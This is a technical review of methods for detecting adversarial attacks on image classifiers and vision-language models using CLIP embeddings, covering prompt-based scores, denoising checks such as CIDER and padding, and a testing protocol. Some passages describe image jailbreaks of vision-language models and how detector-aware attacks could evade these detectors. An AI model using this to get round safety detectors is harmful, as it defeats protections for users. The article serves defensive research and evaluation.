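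The text prompts also help detect attacks. Krakover and colleagues first tried a detector without prompts, which measured how close an image's embedding was to the region where the embeddings of strongly attacked images cluster. Its AUC averaged 0.817 over the seven attacks, while A4D's averages for the four classifiers range from 0.850 to 0.933.

None of the seven attacks was designed to evade the detector, and none is a patch attack. An adaptive attacker could easily target u · w because it is a smooth function of the image. They wouldn't need the operator's 200 images, because CLIP and the prompts are public and any similar collection of images would give a similar w. They would still have to fool the classifier within the same perturbation limit, but the score depends on cosine shifts of one or two hundredths, and an attacker with CLIP's gradients can move a cosine much further than that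 at 8/255.

### How to choose the prompts

Krakover and colleagues call A4D zero-shot, and it requires no model training or fitting to attacked images. But they did use attacked images to design it. They chose the prompts by hand based on how well each performed on a validation set, and measuring whether a prompt separates attacked images from clean ones requires examples of both.

They also compared several ways of combining the ten similarities, using clean images and all seven attacks on DeiT-Small. The principal component had the highest average AUC, at 0.925. Its figures are identical to the main results for DeiT-Small, so they aren't an independent test. The other three classifiers are a better test, and A4D still performed well on two of them. It is not yet known whether A4D would work as well against an attack that wasn't used in designing it.

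The second dataset, StreetSurfaceVis, might have helped to answer this. It is a set of road photographs that appeared after CLIP, so CLIP cannot have trained on it. However, the main results table gives no separate figures for it.

The wording of the prompts matters a great deal. "An image with noise" separates clean images from attacked ones well, while "A noisy image" hardly separates them for any of the attacks. Wang, Chan and Loy (2022), in *Exploring CLIP for Assessing the Look and Feel of Images*, found the same sensitivity when they used CLIP to rate the quality of photographs. They measured the rank correlation with human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On the KonIQ-10k collection, the prompts "Good photo." and "Bad photo." reached 0.695. Putting the same adjectives into the pattern "A photo of [text]." gave 0.116. "A photo of good." is ungrammatical,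 which may explain part of the drop. But changing only the adjectives, to "High quality photo." and "Low quality photo.", also lowered the correlation, to 0.537.

Wang and colleagues pair opposite prompts to reduce ambiguity. Alone, "a clean image" can describe a picture without noise or a picture of someone cleaning. Paired with "Noisy photo.", the prompt "Clean photo." can only sensibly refer to noise. Comparing the two similarities also cancels any shift that affects both equally, as in Multi-Shield. A4D has no such pairs. If they were added, a real opposite would be a better choice than "An image without noise", because CLIP tends to ignore negation.

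Wang and colleagues also found that CLIP responds poorly to specialist terms such as "Rule of thirds". Several of A4D's prompts work even though they are just as technical. A prompt's meaning therefore only roughly predicts how well it will perform, so a builder has to measure its performance.

Several prompts are better than one if their errors differ. Suppose an attack raises each prompt's similarity by one standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, a single prompt gives an AUC of 0.76. Summing ten standardised similarities raises the AUC to 0.78 if their pairwise correlation is 0.8, to 0.88 if it is 0.3, and to 0.95 if it is 0.1. Krakover and colleagues therefore looked for prompts with low correlations.

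If the correlations are very low, however, no direction stands out among the clean images, and weights computed from 200 images would depend partly on chance. A plain average is then safer. On DeiT-Small, averaging the similarities after converting them to percentiles gave an AUC of 0.910, slightly below the principal component's 0.925.

Different prompts don't always add useful information. In *MADPromptS*, Caldeira, Boutros and Damer (2025) used CLIP to detect face morphs, which blend two people's faces so that both people can pass a passport check with the same picture. They wrote three sets of 20 prompts, which varied the person's identity, pose or appearance, and averaged the prompt embeddings within each class (genuine or morphed). Some sets did not help, but combining others improved detection further. The operator averages the embeddings only once, so this adds no computation per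 image.

A builder could start with 30 or 40 candidate prompts in several sentence patterns, select among them using FGSM and PGD, and then report results on CW, Square and a patch attack, none of which were used in the selection. If the results on those three attacks are much worse, the selected prompts are overfit to FGSM and PGD.

### Compression, sharpening and camera type

A4D assumes that CLIP's embedding reflects changes too small to see. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence for this in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. They processed ImageNet pictures in slightly different ways and trained a linear classifier to recognise the processing from the embeddings of 47 frozen encoders. With CLIP-type encoders, the classifier could tell which of six levels of JPEG compression, three levels of sharpening or three levels of resizing had been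 applied, and it was right more than 80% of the time for each. Encoders trained on images alone, without labels or texts, generally did worst. The researchers suspect CLIP-type models are so sensitive because their training includes little deliberate distortion of the images.

The embeddings also contain traces of the camera. Ramos and colleagues covered 95% of each picture to hide its content, then trained a linear classifier to identify the camera's manufacturer from the embedding. It was right more than 20% of the time with every CLIP-type encoder and more than 30% with some, while guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. In a collection of uncovered photographs, they also looked up each picture's ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space of CLIP ViT-L/14. On average, 70% of the neighbours came from the same type of camera as the picture (smartphone or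 not), compared with 59% for a SigLIP encoder.

The same sensitivity can cause false alarms when a website changes its compression setting or a phone update sharpens pictures more strongly, because A4D's score does not separate such a change from an attack. Krakover and colleagues list their method's need for representative clean images as a limitation.

Before using such a detector, an operator can recompress, sharpen and resize a thousand clean images and count how many then exceed the threshold. If many do, each source of images needs its own threshold and its own 200 clean examples. Differences in processing can also inflate a detector's test results. If the clean test images are JPEG files and the attacked ones are not, the detector may be recognising the file format, so both sets should go through the same processing steps.

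### Seventy prompts about content

The response-profile detector that Vashagh and Razavi-Far published in October 2026 uses 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. The attacks in their tests target a CLIP-style zero-shot classifier, and the detector uses that classifier's encoder. Multi-Shield would be useless here, because the two predictions it compares would come from the same encoder and always match. But an ordinary attack only has to change which class prompt scores highest, and it does not control the image's similarity to unrelated prompts.

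The detector turns the 70 similarities into 43 numbers:

- For each of the seven categories, it records the sum of the positive similarities, the average, the standard deviation and the maximum (28 numbers).
- Two numbers describe how evenly the sums spread over the categories and how far the largest is ahead of the next.
- Eight numbers measure whether related prompts have similar scores.
- Two residuals measure how far the scores in the two strongest categories lie from those of clean images, taking into account how the scores usually vary together.
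- Two numbers measure how much the embedding and the similarities change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or altered in contrast.
- The last number is the length of the image embedding before scaling.

To compare related prompts, the detector links each prompt to those with the most similar text embeddings. One of the eight numbers is the energy of this network,

E(x) = Σ Aᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ)²

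with the sum running over all linked pairs of prompts, where sᵢ is the image's similarity to prompt i and Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link. A dog picture would normally have fairly similar scores for "wolf" and "fox". If an attack raises one and lowers the other, the energy rises.

The sums differ only slightly between categories. In the paper's example, a picture of a ship, their entropy, which measures how evenly they are spread, is 1.923, compared with 1.946 for a perfectly even spread over seven categories. The detector therefore rescales each of the 43 numbers by its variation among clean images before passing them to a small neural network with three hidden layers. Only this network needs training, which requires both clean and attacked images.

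Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three datasets (CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet) with three encoders. The attack budget was 0.03 of the brightness range for STL-10 and 0.04 (about 10/255) for the other two datasets. MI-FGSM is an iterative version of FGSM that carries over momentum from earlier steps, and Flow bends the image slightly instead of changing its colours. The table gives the AUC averaged over the nine combinations of dataset and encoder. The last column gives the results for a simple detector that uses only the highest class probability.

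| Attack | Trained on the same attack | Trained on PGD only | Class probability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.855 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.978 | 0.950 | 0.873 |
| AutoAttack | 0.984 | 0.968 | 0.939 |
| CW | 0.981 | 0.945 | 0.781 |
| Flow | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.853 |

The detector works well on attacks it was not trained on, with an AUC of at least 0.901 in all 36 cross-attack tests. The results for CW and Flow are stronger evidence of this than those for MI-FGSM and AutoAttack, which work much like PGD.

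The class probability works better than its averages suggest. It needs no attacked images for training, so the fairest comparison is with the middle column, where it was ahead in 10 of the 36 tests. On Tiny-ImageNet with ViT-B/16, it even had a higher AUC on PGD than the detector trained on PGD (0.994 versus 0.982). With ViT-B/32 on the same dataset, the gap was larger for CW (0.995 versus 0.917) and AutoAttack (0.970 versus 0.910).

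The number of classes probably explains this. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, so CLIP is rarely very confident about a clean image. In these tests, CW was set to make the wrong class's logit exceed all others by 10, which corresponds to a probability of at least 99%. That confidence stands out on Tiny-ImageNet, but many clean images come close to it on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which have ten classes each. An attacker can avoid standing out by aiming for a smaller lead, so high confidence is not a dependable warning sign.

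Vashagh and Razavi-Far also removed groups of features to find out what each contributes. These results are for CIFAR-10 with ViT-B/16 under PGD:

| Features used | AUC | Attacks caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Categories only | 0.947 | 74.1% |
| Categories and residuals | 0.953 | 76.5% |
| Categories and related prompts | 0.967 | 84.0% |
| Categories, related prompts and residuals | 0.972 | 86.6% |
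| Categories and stability | 0.978 | 88.3% |
| All 43 | 0.987 | 92.9% |

The two stability numbers improve detection the most, but they also take the longest to compute, because the encoder has to process three altered copies of each image. The full detector takes 29 to 30 milliseconds per image on an A100. A version that processes only the original takes 13, and the class probability takes 6. Adding the stability numbers reduces the share of missed attacks from 13.4% to 7.1%. An operator can save most of the extra time by computing them only for images with borderline results from the shorter version.

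### The response profile under a detector-aware attack

Vashagh and Razavi-Far repeated some of the tests with an attack that also optimises against the detector. They used ViT-B/16 and generated new attacked images for each detector they compared.

| Dataset | PGD | CW | Flow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.824 | 0.786 | 0.769 | 0.793 |
| STL-10 | 0.860 | 0.814 | 0.841 | 0.838 |

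Without that extra optimisation, the averages for the same three attacks were 0.995 on CIFAR-10 and 0.986 on STL-10. If scores for clean and adversarial images were normally distributed with equal spread, the lower averages with the optimisation would correspond to catching about 31% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 40% on STL-10 at a false-positive rate of 5%, so the detector would miss most attacks by informed attackers. Four detectors that use only distances between image embeddings did worse in the same test, with averages between 0.648 and 0.752.

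Even these figures may be optimistic. The description of the attack omits its loss function and how it balances fooling the classifier against avoiding detection, and a badly balanced attack makes any detector look stronger. Still, the adaptive test is one reason to prefer the response-profile detector to A4D, since an AUC of 0.8 under such a test is more useful to a cautious operator than 0.99 without one.

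### Training an adapter and the prompts

A builder who has attacked images can go further and train part of the comparison itself. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, did this for photographs of faces. They added a small network, called an adapter, after CLIP's image encoder. It takes the embedding f and mixes a transformed version A(f) back into it:

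f* = α A(f) + (1 − α) f

where α sets the strength of the change. They also replaced the wording of the two prompts with vectors that training adjusts freely, leaving only the class names "Clean" and "Adversarial" as text. CLIP's own weights remain frozen. The adapter and the prompt vectors together have about 0.59 million adjustable values.

The researchers trained this detector on 1,999 clean faces and 8,000 attacked ones, with 1,000 from each of eight attacks. It classified 99.87% of the test images correctly for seven of the attacks and 99.80% for the eighth, TIPIM, which is designed to hide people's identities from face recognition. Training only the prompt vectors, about 12,000 values, gave around 99.5% accuracy. The work also qualifies Krakover and colleagues' statement that they know of no earlier use of CLIP for detecting adversarial attacks. A4D is distinctive because it needs no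 training.

The detector was 99.87% accurate, but most of the test images were attacks. Comparing accuracy with macro-F1, which weights the clean and attacked classes equally, suggests that only about 7% of the images were clean. Accuracy was the same for seven different attacks, so most of the errors were probably clean faces wrongly flagged as attacks. If so, the detector flagged nearly 2% of all clean faces.

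When Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained the detector on FGSM alone, its accuracy stayed above 98% on six of the seven other attacks but fell to 94.5% on TIPIM, with a macro-F1 of 84.4%. These figures suggest that it missed about 6% of the TIPIM images, which is still a good result for an unfamiliar attack. However, all eight attacks use gradients, and none was designed to evade the detector.

Training can help because a frozen CLIP model is only moderately good at identifying what is wrong with a picture. *AutoDIR* (2023), a paper on repairing damaged images, tested how well several models could distinguish seven kinds of damage and undamaged pictures. The original CLIP was right 62% of the time and an ordinarily fine-tuned CLIP 83%. Accuracy rose to 98% with an extra training term meant to make the embeddings reflect a picture's quality instead of its content. Attacks are a different kind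 of damage, but a detector faces the same difficulty, because differences in content can hide the small shift that an attack causes.

The detector gives up some of its independence in return. It needs attacked images for training, and what it learns may apply only to the kind of picture and attack it has seen. Faces from one collection, all cropped in a similar way, are much more uniform than the uploads to a typical website. An ordinary ResNet-18 classifier with no text at all reached 97.9% on FGSM in the same study, which suggests that the task was fairly easy. (The images for that comparison numbered 1,999 clean and 8,000 attacked, exactly as in the training set, and the paper doesn't make clear whether they were different images.)

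Training also makes the prompts unreadable, because a trained prompt vector doesn't correspond to particular words. By contrast, an operator can see from A4D's ten similarities that an image scored unusually high on "unnatural texture", although this only hints at the cause. When a detector with trained prompts starts flagging clean pictures from a new camera, the operator can't fix it by rewording a prompt and has to collect new examples and train it again.

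## Measuring how the similarity changes when the image is altered

A detector can also alter the image and measure how much its similarity to a text changes. Removing noise or adding a border disturbs the finely tuned pattern of pixel changes that an attack relies on, but usually leaves the real content recognisable. Each image serves as its own baseline, so it matters less that some clean images match a text much better than others.

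### Why the change can be more informative than the level

Suppose the similarities of clean images to some text have a standard deviation of 0.03, and an attack raises the similarity by 0.03. If the similarities of clean and attacked images are normally distributed with equal spread, detection using the similarity alone has an AUC of only 0.76. Suppose the detector instead denoises every image and records how far the similarity falls. If denoising removes two thirds of the attack's effect, the similarity falls by 0.02 more for attacked images than for clean ones.

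That gap is smaller than the original 0.03, but the spread shrinks even more. For two measurements with the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

σ√(2(1 − ρ))

If the similarities before and after denoising have a correlation of 0.95, this is about 0.0095. The AUC rises to 0.93, and the detector catches 68% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate, up from 26%.

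This works only if the alteration is gentle enough to keep the similarities before and after it highly correlated. With a correlation of 0.7, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.023 and the AUC drops to 0.73, slightly worse than using the plain similarity. In this example, measuring the change is better only if the correlation exceeds about 0.78.

Adversarial perturbations are fragile for the same reason that transferred attacks are weak, which is that some pixel changes counteract the attack and cancel out others. If altering the image reverses the effect of 40% of the pixel changes, the net effect drops to a fifth. A slight blur barely affects a dog in a photograph, because the dog covers thousands of pixels with large, consistent differences in brightness. However, attackers can optimise a perturbation to survive a known alteration.

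### How CIDER works

*Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to images that jailbreak a vision-language model, making it answer requests it should refuse. The attacker adjusts the pixels until the model becomes likely to give a harmful answer. The researchers expected such an image to take on some of the harmful query's meaning.

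To check this, they paired 40 harmful queries with five attacked images and five clean ImageNet photographs, and measured the similarities with LLaVA-1.5's encoders. For a given query, the attacked image was almost always closer than the clean one. But the similarities varied so much from query to query that the two groups overlapped, and a single threshold could not separate them well.

Their detector, CIDER, therefore denoises the image with a diffusion model, a network that removes noise in many small steps. It runs 350 steps and embeds the result after every 50. With x as the original image, x_d as a denoised version and q as the user's query, CIDER flags the image if any of the seven versions satisfies

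cos(x, q) − cos(x_d, q) > τ

The system then refuses to answer. Xu and colleagues set τ so that 95% of clean pairs pass.

The table shows three images with invented similarities to the same harmful query, for a threshold of 0.015.

| Image | Original | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps | 350 steps | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop, clean | 0.240 | 0.239 | 0.237 | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.008 |
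| Garden, attacked | 0.240 | 0.231 | 0.223 | 0.211 | 0.202 | 0.038 |
| Beach, attacked | 0.190 | 0.184 | 0.177 | 0.166 | 0.158 | 0.032 |

The workshop and garden pictures start with the same similarity to the query, so no threshold on that starting value could tell them apart. After 100 steps, the garden picture's similarity has fallen by 0.017 and it fails the check, while the clean workshop picture passes. The beach picture also fails, although it starts out less similar to the query than the workshop picture.

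If an attack has moved an image's embedding away from that of its true caption, denoising the image should raise the similarity between the two, so a check that uses the caption would need to look for a rise in similarity rather than a drop.

Denoising weakens the attack, but many of the denoised images still jailbroke the model. When Xu and colleagues passed these images to the model instead of refusing to answer, they kept the model useful but lost much of the protection. They also tried a traditional filter that averages similar parts of the picture, which gave slightly weaker protection on average and lower scores on ordinary questions.

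### Detection results and the number of images behind them

CIDER detected 79.7% of the attacks in the main test. Xu and colleagues compared it with Jailguard, a detector that alters the input several times and measures how much the target model's responses differ. Jailguard's detection rate therefore depends on the target model, while CIDER's is the same for all of them because it doesn't use the target model.

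| Target model | Jailguard detection | No defence | With CIDER | With Jailguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.5% | 6.4 | 7.4 | 53.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 32.3% | 5.5 | 6.5 | 47.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 69.5% | 37.0 | 38.0 | 313.8 |
| Qwen-VL | 77.5% | 6.0 | 7.0 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4V | 94.0% | 7.6 | 8.6 | 61.0 |

CIDER is clearly faster. The detection rates are harder to compare because the researchers did not set the two detectors to the same false-positive rate.

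CIDER also reduced the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 60% to 0% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 57% to 9% on MiniGPT-4. If the attacks it missed had worked as often as the others, about 12% of all attempts would still have succeeded on LLaVA-1.5. Evidently, most of the missed attacks would have failed there anyway.

The main weakness of the evidence is the small number of images. The test set had 800 pairs but only 160 different queries, which implies five attacked images. There may have been only four, which would give 640 pairs, because the exact figure of 79.69% matches 510 out of 640 but no whole number out of 800.

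If the 800 pairs were independent, the true detection rate would probably be between 77% and 82%. But pairs that share an image also share its perturbation. If detection depended entirely on the image, the result would be equivalent to catching about four attacks out of five, which is compatible with a true rate from 28% to 99%. The real uncertainty is somewhere between these two extremes. The test covers a good variety of queries but too few attacked images to show how CIDER would handle a larger set of them.

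CIDER had similar results in two further tests, detecting 81.4% of attacks with 200 queries from another collection, RedTeam-2k, and 93.9% with images from a different attack, ImgJP. The ImgJP result is more useful because it suggests that the method isn't limited to one way of making the images.

### The cost in ordinary use

Xu and colleagues measured usefulness with MM-Vet, a benchmark of ordinary questions about pictures in which GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 1. Scores fell by about 30% with CIDER. If a refusal scores zero and CIDER refuses easy and hard questions equally often, it must have refused about 30% of these harmless questions, six times the intended 5%.

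The choice of clean pairs probably explains much of this. The researchers set the threshold on clean photographs paired with unrelated harmful queries. These pairs start with little similarity, so denoising can't lower it much. A picture of a dog paired with a question about its breed starts with more similarity, which denoising can reduce by blurring the dog. The losses on MM-Vet fit this explanation, as they were largest for recognition, knowledge and language generation and small for reading text, spatial questions and mathematics.

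The seven comparisons may have added to the problem, because the formula for choosing τ compares the original with one denoised version, while the detector flags an image if any of the seven versions fails. If each comparison wrongly flags 5% of clean pairs, the total could be as high as 35%, although it would normally be much lower because the seven results are closely related. It would be better to set the threshold using the largest of the seven drops in similarity, measured on clean images paired with real users' questions about them.

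*MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of jailbreak attacks and defences, is the closest thing to an outside test of CIDER, although two of its four authors also developed CIDER. Averaged over six models, CIDER cut the success rate of ImgJP from 42.1% to 2.7%. It was less reliable against the attack from CIDER's main test. When pixels changed by up to 16 brightness levels, CIDER cut the success rate from 36.5% to 4.3%, but when they changed by up to 64 levels, it cut the rate only from 36.6% to 12.0%. Each version of this attack reused one image for all queries, with a second image for the MiniGPT-4 models. The difference between the two versions therefore comes from a handful of images, which supports the suspicion that detection depends heavily on the image.

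The results for two versions of LLaVA show a trade-off between strictness and usefulness. Without CIDER, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 had almost the same MM-Vet score, 0.306 and 0.305. With CIDER, LLaVA-1.5 dropped to 0.191 and LLaVA-1.6 to 0.262, while the 64-level attack succeeded 0% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and 18% on LLaVA-1.6. CIDER's decision doesn't depend on the target model, so the settings were probably stricter for LLaVA-1.5. If so, the stricter settings fully protected that model but also led to many refused questions.

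Jailguard lowered the scores of both LLaVA versions less than CIDER did, to 0.285 and 0.298. But it lowered the smaller MiniGPT-4's score much more, from 0.227 to 0.044, compared with 0.130 under CIDER. Weng and colleagues conclude that both detectors may reject many clean inputs.

### Adding a border

Like the first-stage filter in VALD, a detector can leave out the text and compare the image's embedding directly with that of an altered copy. If u and u′ are these embeddings, scaled to length one, and v is the query's, the fall that CIDER measures is

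u · v − u′ · v = (u − u′) · v

The change in similarity to the query measures only movement towards or away from the query. The cosine between u and u′, the embeddings of the original and altered images, captures movement in any direction, so it can reveal attacks whose target text is unknown. But it also reacts to harmless changes that don't affect the similarity to the query.

*TTP* (test-time padding; Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adds a plain border around the image and embeds it again. If the cosine between the two embeddings is above 0.8, the system treats the image as clean. Otherwise, it treats the image as attacked and tries to repair the answer. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, so the system reacts only when the border changes the embedding a lot.

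The researchers attacked CLIP itself on eight datasets, using PGD with 100 steps and a budget of 4/255. For ViT-B/32, the table gives the percentage of images correctly classified as clean or attacked.

| Images | Black border | White border | Random border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 99.8 | 99.6 | 97.6 |
| Aircraft | 99.7 | 99.8 | 92.3 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 99.1 | 98.5 | 94.9 |
| Flowers | 95.8 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
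| Textures (DTD) | 95.7 | 96.2 | 90.7 |
| Average of all eight datasets | 98.5 | 98.7 | 95.8 |

These are strong results for one extra pass through the encoder. Li and colleagues used the same threshold for all the datasets and for two other CLIP models. A wider border separates the two groups better up to a point, but a very wide one disturbs clean images too.

Even with 98.5% accuracy, the detector could raise a troublesome number of false alarms. If half the images were clean and every error were a false alarm, it would flag 3% of clean images on average and nearly 9% of the clean textures.

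For other attacks, Li and colleagues report how often the final answer was right instead of how often the system detected the attack, so the evidence on detection is thinner. On the flower pictures under Carlini-Wagner, the system answered correctly 54.1% of the time, compared with 0.8% for CLIP alone. Images that pass the check get CLIP's ordinary answer, so the system must have flagged at least 53% of the attacks. The true share is probably much higher, because the repair often fails on images the system has flagged. Under PGD, for example, the system flagged nearly all attacks but answered correctly only 39.7% of the time on average with ViT-B/32, while CLIP got 57.4% of clean images right.

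All these attacks targeted the encoder that did the checking. A perturbation made for an unrelated classifier may barely change CLIP's embedding, and a border would then have little to undo. TTP therefore complements Multi-Shield, which works best when the attack has not affected the checking encoder. I don't expect TTP to replace a check on the classifier's answer.

### Adding noise, and which way the score moves

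Random noise is an even simpler alteration, but attacked images can respond to it in the opposite way. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, measured how far noise n moves the output f of CLIP's image encoder, relative to the output's length:

‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

When noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255 was added, the embeddings of images attacked with PGD moved *less* than those of clean images, and they became unusually sensitive only under stronger noise. Xing and colleagues call this false stability and suggest that the attack traps the image in a region where small changes have little effect on the embedding. Hedge Defense, an earlier defence by other researchers, was based on the opposite observation, that attacked images are more sensitive to small noise.

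Xing and colleagues treat an image as attacked if the ratio is below 0.2. Their system then runs a counterattack, a new perturbation that pushes the embedding away from where the attacker left it. Li and colleagues found that this noise test was much less accurate than padding and varied widely between datasets and CLIP models.

A later version, DOC, replaces the distance with a cosine and averages over several noisy copies. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, a paper at the AI conference AAAI 2026, define this directional sensitivity score as

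D(x) = 1 − (1/M) Σ cos(f(x + nₘ), f(x))

where M is the number of noisy copies and the sum runs over all of them. Averaging makes the score less dependent on a single random draw, and the cosine ignores changes in the embedding's length. DOC uses the score to decide how strongly to counterattack, through a weight

w = σ( γ (τ − D(x)) )

where σ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1 and γ sets how sharply the weight changes around the threshold τ.

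Jiang and colleagues tested the score by adding it to Xing and colleagues' method, with no other change. On 16 datasets, average accuracy on clean images rose from 55.7% to 58.2%, and accuracy under PGD at 4/255 rose from 21.4% to 23.4%. The full DOC method reached 31.0% under PGD, but the further gain came from a more varied counterattack. The score helps a little in deciding which images to leave alone, but these accuracies don't measure how many attacks it would catch as a detector.

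If γ is positive, Jiang and colleagues' formula conflicts with their written explanation of the score. They write that a low score suggests a clean image and a high score suggests an attack, but the formula gives the strongest counterattack to images with low scores, which matches Xing and colleagues' finding that attacked images are too stable. Someone who reuses the score and follows the written explanation could flag the clean images.

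The results for padding and noise are compatible if weak noise leaves the perturbation largely intact while a border disrupts it. Whether the similarity rises or falls therefore has to be measured for each alteration and strength, on both clean and attacked images. The direction may also differ for single-step FGSM, because Xing and colleagues based their finding on attacks with many steps.

### Clean images that react like attacked ones

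Fine textures are a likely source of false alarms. A denoiser can remove the weave of a fabric or the grain of wood as if it were noise, and a close-up of the material may then no longer resemble its description. In Li and colleagues' padding tests, the texture dataset had the lowest accuracy with black, white and random borders, which suggests that textures are difficult for more than one kind of alteration.

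Small text should be vulnerable too, because its letters are only a few pixels wide and visible words strongly influence CLIP's embedding. Still, CIDER had little effect on MM-Vet's text-reading questions, perhaps because a question such as "What does the sign say?" matches the picture about equally well whether the letters are sharp or blurred. Comparing the image directly with its altered copy lacks this protection, so an operator who handles receipts or screenshots should test those images separately.

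With weak noise, clean images whose embeddings hardly change are at risk of being mistaken for adversarial ones. DOC lowered clean-image accuracy by 17.8 percentage points on ImageNet, 13.3 on pictures of pets and 11.4 on scenes, compared with an average of 3.3 over 16 datasets. In tests by Xing and colleagues, random noise of the same strength barely changed CLIP's accuracy on these three datasets, so the losses probably came from counterattacks on clean images that the score had failed to recognise as clean.

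The extra computation time depends mostly on how the image is altered. TTP needs one additional encoder pass, and DOC's score needs one for each noisy copy. Each pass should take roughly 5 milliseconds on hardware similar to an A100, where the response-profile detector's three altered copies added about 16 milliseconds. CIDER's denoising and seven extra embeddings add about a second, which is acceptable for a model that takes six seconds to write an answer but far too slow for a classifier that sorts hundreds of images per second.

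## Testing a detector against FGSM, PGD and adversarial patches

Reported detection rates come from tests with different target models, attack budgets, image datasets and detection thresholds, so comparing them is rarely fair. Anyone choosing between detectors has to run them all through the same test, and the set-up of that test can affect the result as much as the choice of detector.

### The test in order

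1. Name the target model and the checking encoder, with exact versions, and state whether they share any weights.
2. Fix the attack settings: budget, step size, number of steps and number of random starts.
3. Run the attacks and keep the images on which they succeeded.
4. Split the data by source image, so that a picture and its attacked version always stay together.
5. Set the threshold on clean images only, and leave it alone from then on.
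6. Report the results separately for each attack and each budget.

A detector that works against attacks on a separate classifier may fail when the attacker targets the detector's own encoder. A builder who can't predict which model an attacker will target should test both cases, as well as attacks on a closely related encoder.

"PGD at 8/255" is an incomplete description of an attack because it omits the number of steps, their size and the number of starting points. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used 20 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.04 for two of their datasets, but 10 steps of 0.0075 within 0.03 for the third. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, reran PGD from three random starting points per image, and the attack succeeded more often on every dataset. Saving the attacked images as 8-bit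 files before testing also helps, because rounding to whole brightness levels removes the smallest changes, and some attacks that worked in memory will no longer work from the file.

Many attempted attacks fail. On Tiny-ImageNet, a small vision transformer changed its answer for 65% of images at a budget of 4/255, but for only 19% at 0.5/255. A test on all attempts at 0.5/255 would mostly measure whether the detector flags harmless noise. Takahashi and colleagues count any changed answer as a success, even if the attack corrects a mistake. For a detector test, it is better to keep only the images that the target model got right before the attack and wrong after it.

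An attack's success is harder to define when the model writes text. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via a Single Vector*, used two language models as judges. They kept a pair of images only if both classified the answer to the clean image as harmless and the answer to the attacked one as harmful. They discarded many pairs, some because the clean image also produced a harmful answer.

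The results should still include the attack success rate, because the operator cares about attacks that succeed and also evade the detector. If 65% of attempts succeed and the detector misses 10% of those, 6.5% of all attempts succeed undetected.

Splitting the data by source image keeps the clean test images out of the data used to build the detector. Some detectors measure how far a new image lies from a stored set of clean ones. If the clean test images are also in that set, each has a distance of zero from itself, and even a useless detector will separate them perfectly from attacked images. Any images that the builder used to choose prompts or settings also need to stay out of the test set. Vashagh and Razavi-Far fixed separate sets for training, validation and testing (70%, 15% and 15%) and used them for every version of their detector.

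A threshold tuned on attacked images can fail on a new kind of attack. Huang and colleagues set theirs halfway between clean and attacked training examples, and on one test set it caught only 43% of attacks. A different threshold would have caught 87.6%, but they found it by looking at the test results. It would also have raised the false-positive rate from 1% to about 7%, judging by the accuracy scores they report. With a threshold set on clean images, the operator at least knows roughly how many false alarms to expect, regardless of the attack.

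Separate results for each budget show whether an attacker can evade the detector by changing the image less. In a further test by Huang and colleagues, the same detector caught 98% of attacks with no limit on the change, 89% at 64/255 and 70% at 16/255. All of these attacks had produced harmful answers, so choosing the smallest budget did not make them less effective. With 100 images per budget, the true detection rate at 16/255 could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 78%.

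### What each attack tests

FGSM is the easiest attack to find because it leaves coarse noise all over the picture. Krakover and colleagues' wavelet filter, which rivalled A4D on FGSM, had these AUCs:

| Classifier attacked | FGSM | PGD | BIM | Square | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 0.996 | 0.974 | 0.829 | 0.703 | 0.505 |
| ResNet34 | 0.996 | 0.974 | 0.825 | 0.705 | 0.505 |
| DeiT-Small | 0.960 | 0.951 | 0.904 | 0.569 | 0.509 |
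| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.941 | 0.873 | 0.699 | 0.704 | 0.504 |

The filter does slightly worse on PGD than on FGSM, and clearly worse on BIM. PGD and BIM both change many pixels by less than the limit, but PGD starts by adding random noise, some of which probably remains in the finished image.

PGD is a stronger attack than FGSM, but it isn't always harder to detect. On Wide-ResNet, an older detector that measures how unusual the classifier's internal features are had an AUC of 0.671 against FGSM and 0.999 against PGD. PGD keeps altering the image after the classifier's prediction has changed, so the features can end up far from those of any clean image. Someone who tests a detector only against PGD, assuming it will also catch the weaker attack, could miss a serious flaw.

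AutoAttack adds less variety than one would expect from a set of four attacks. The standard version runs them in turn, each only on the images that the classifier still labels correctly. Most of its adversarial images therefore come from the first attack, which is a form of PGD. In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's tests on Tiny-ImageNet, the software ran in a fallback mode with 20 steps of 2/255, which is even closer to ordinary PGD.

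Carlini-Wagner (CW) and DeepFool add too little noise for the filter to detect. A detector that does well against them, as the response-profile detector did against CW, is probably responding to something other than the amount of noise.

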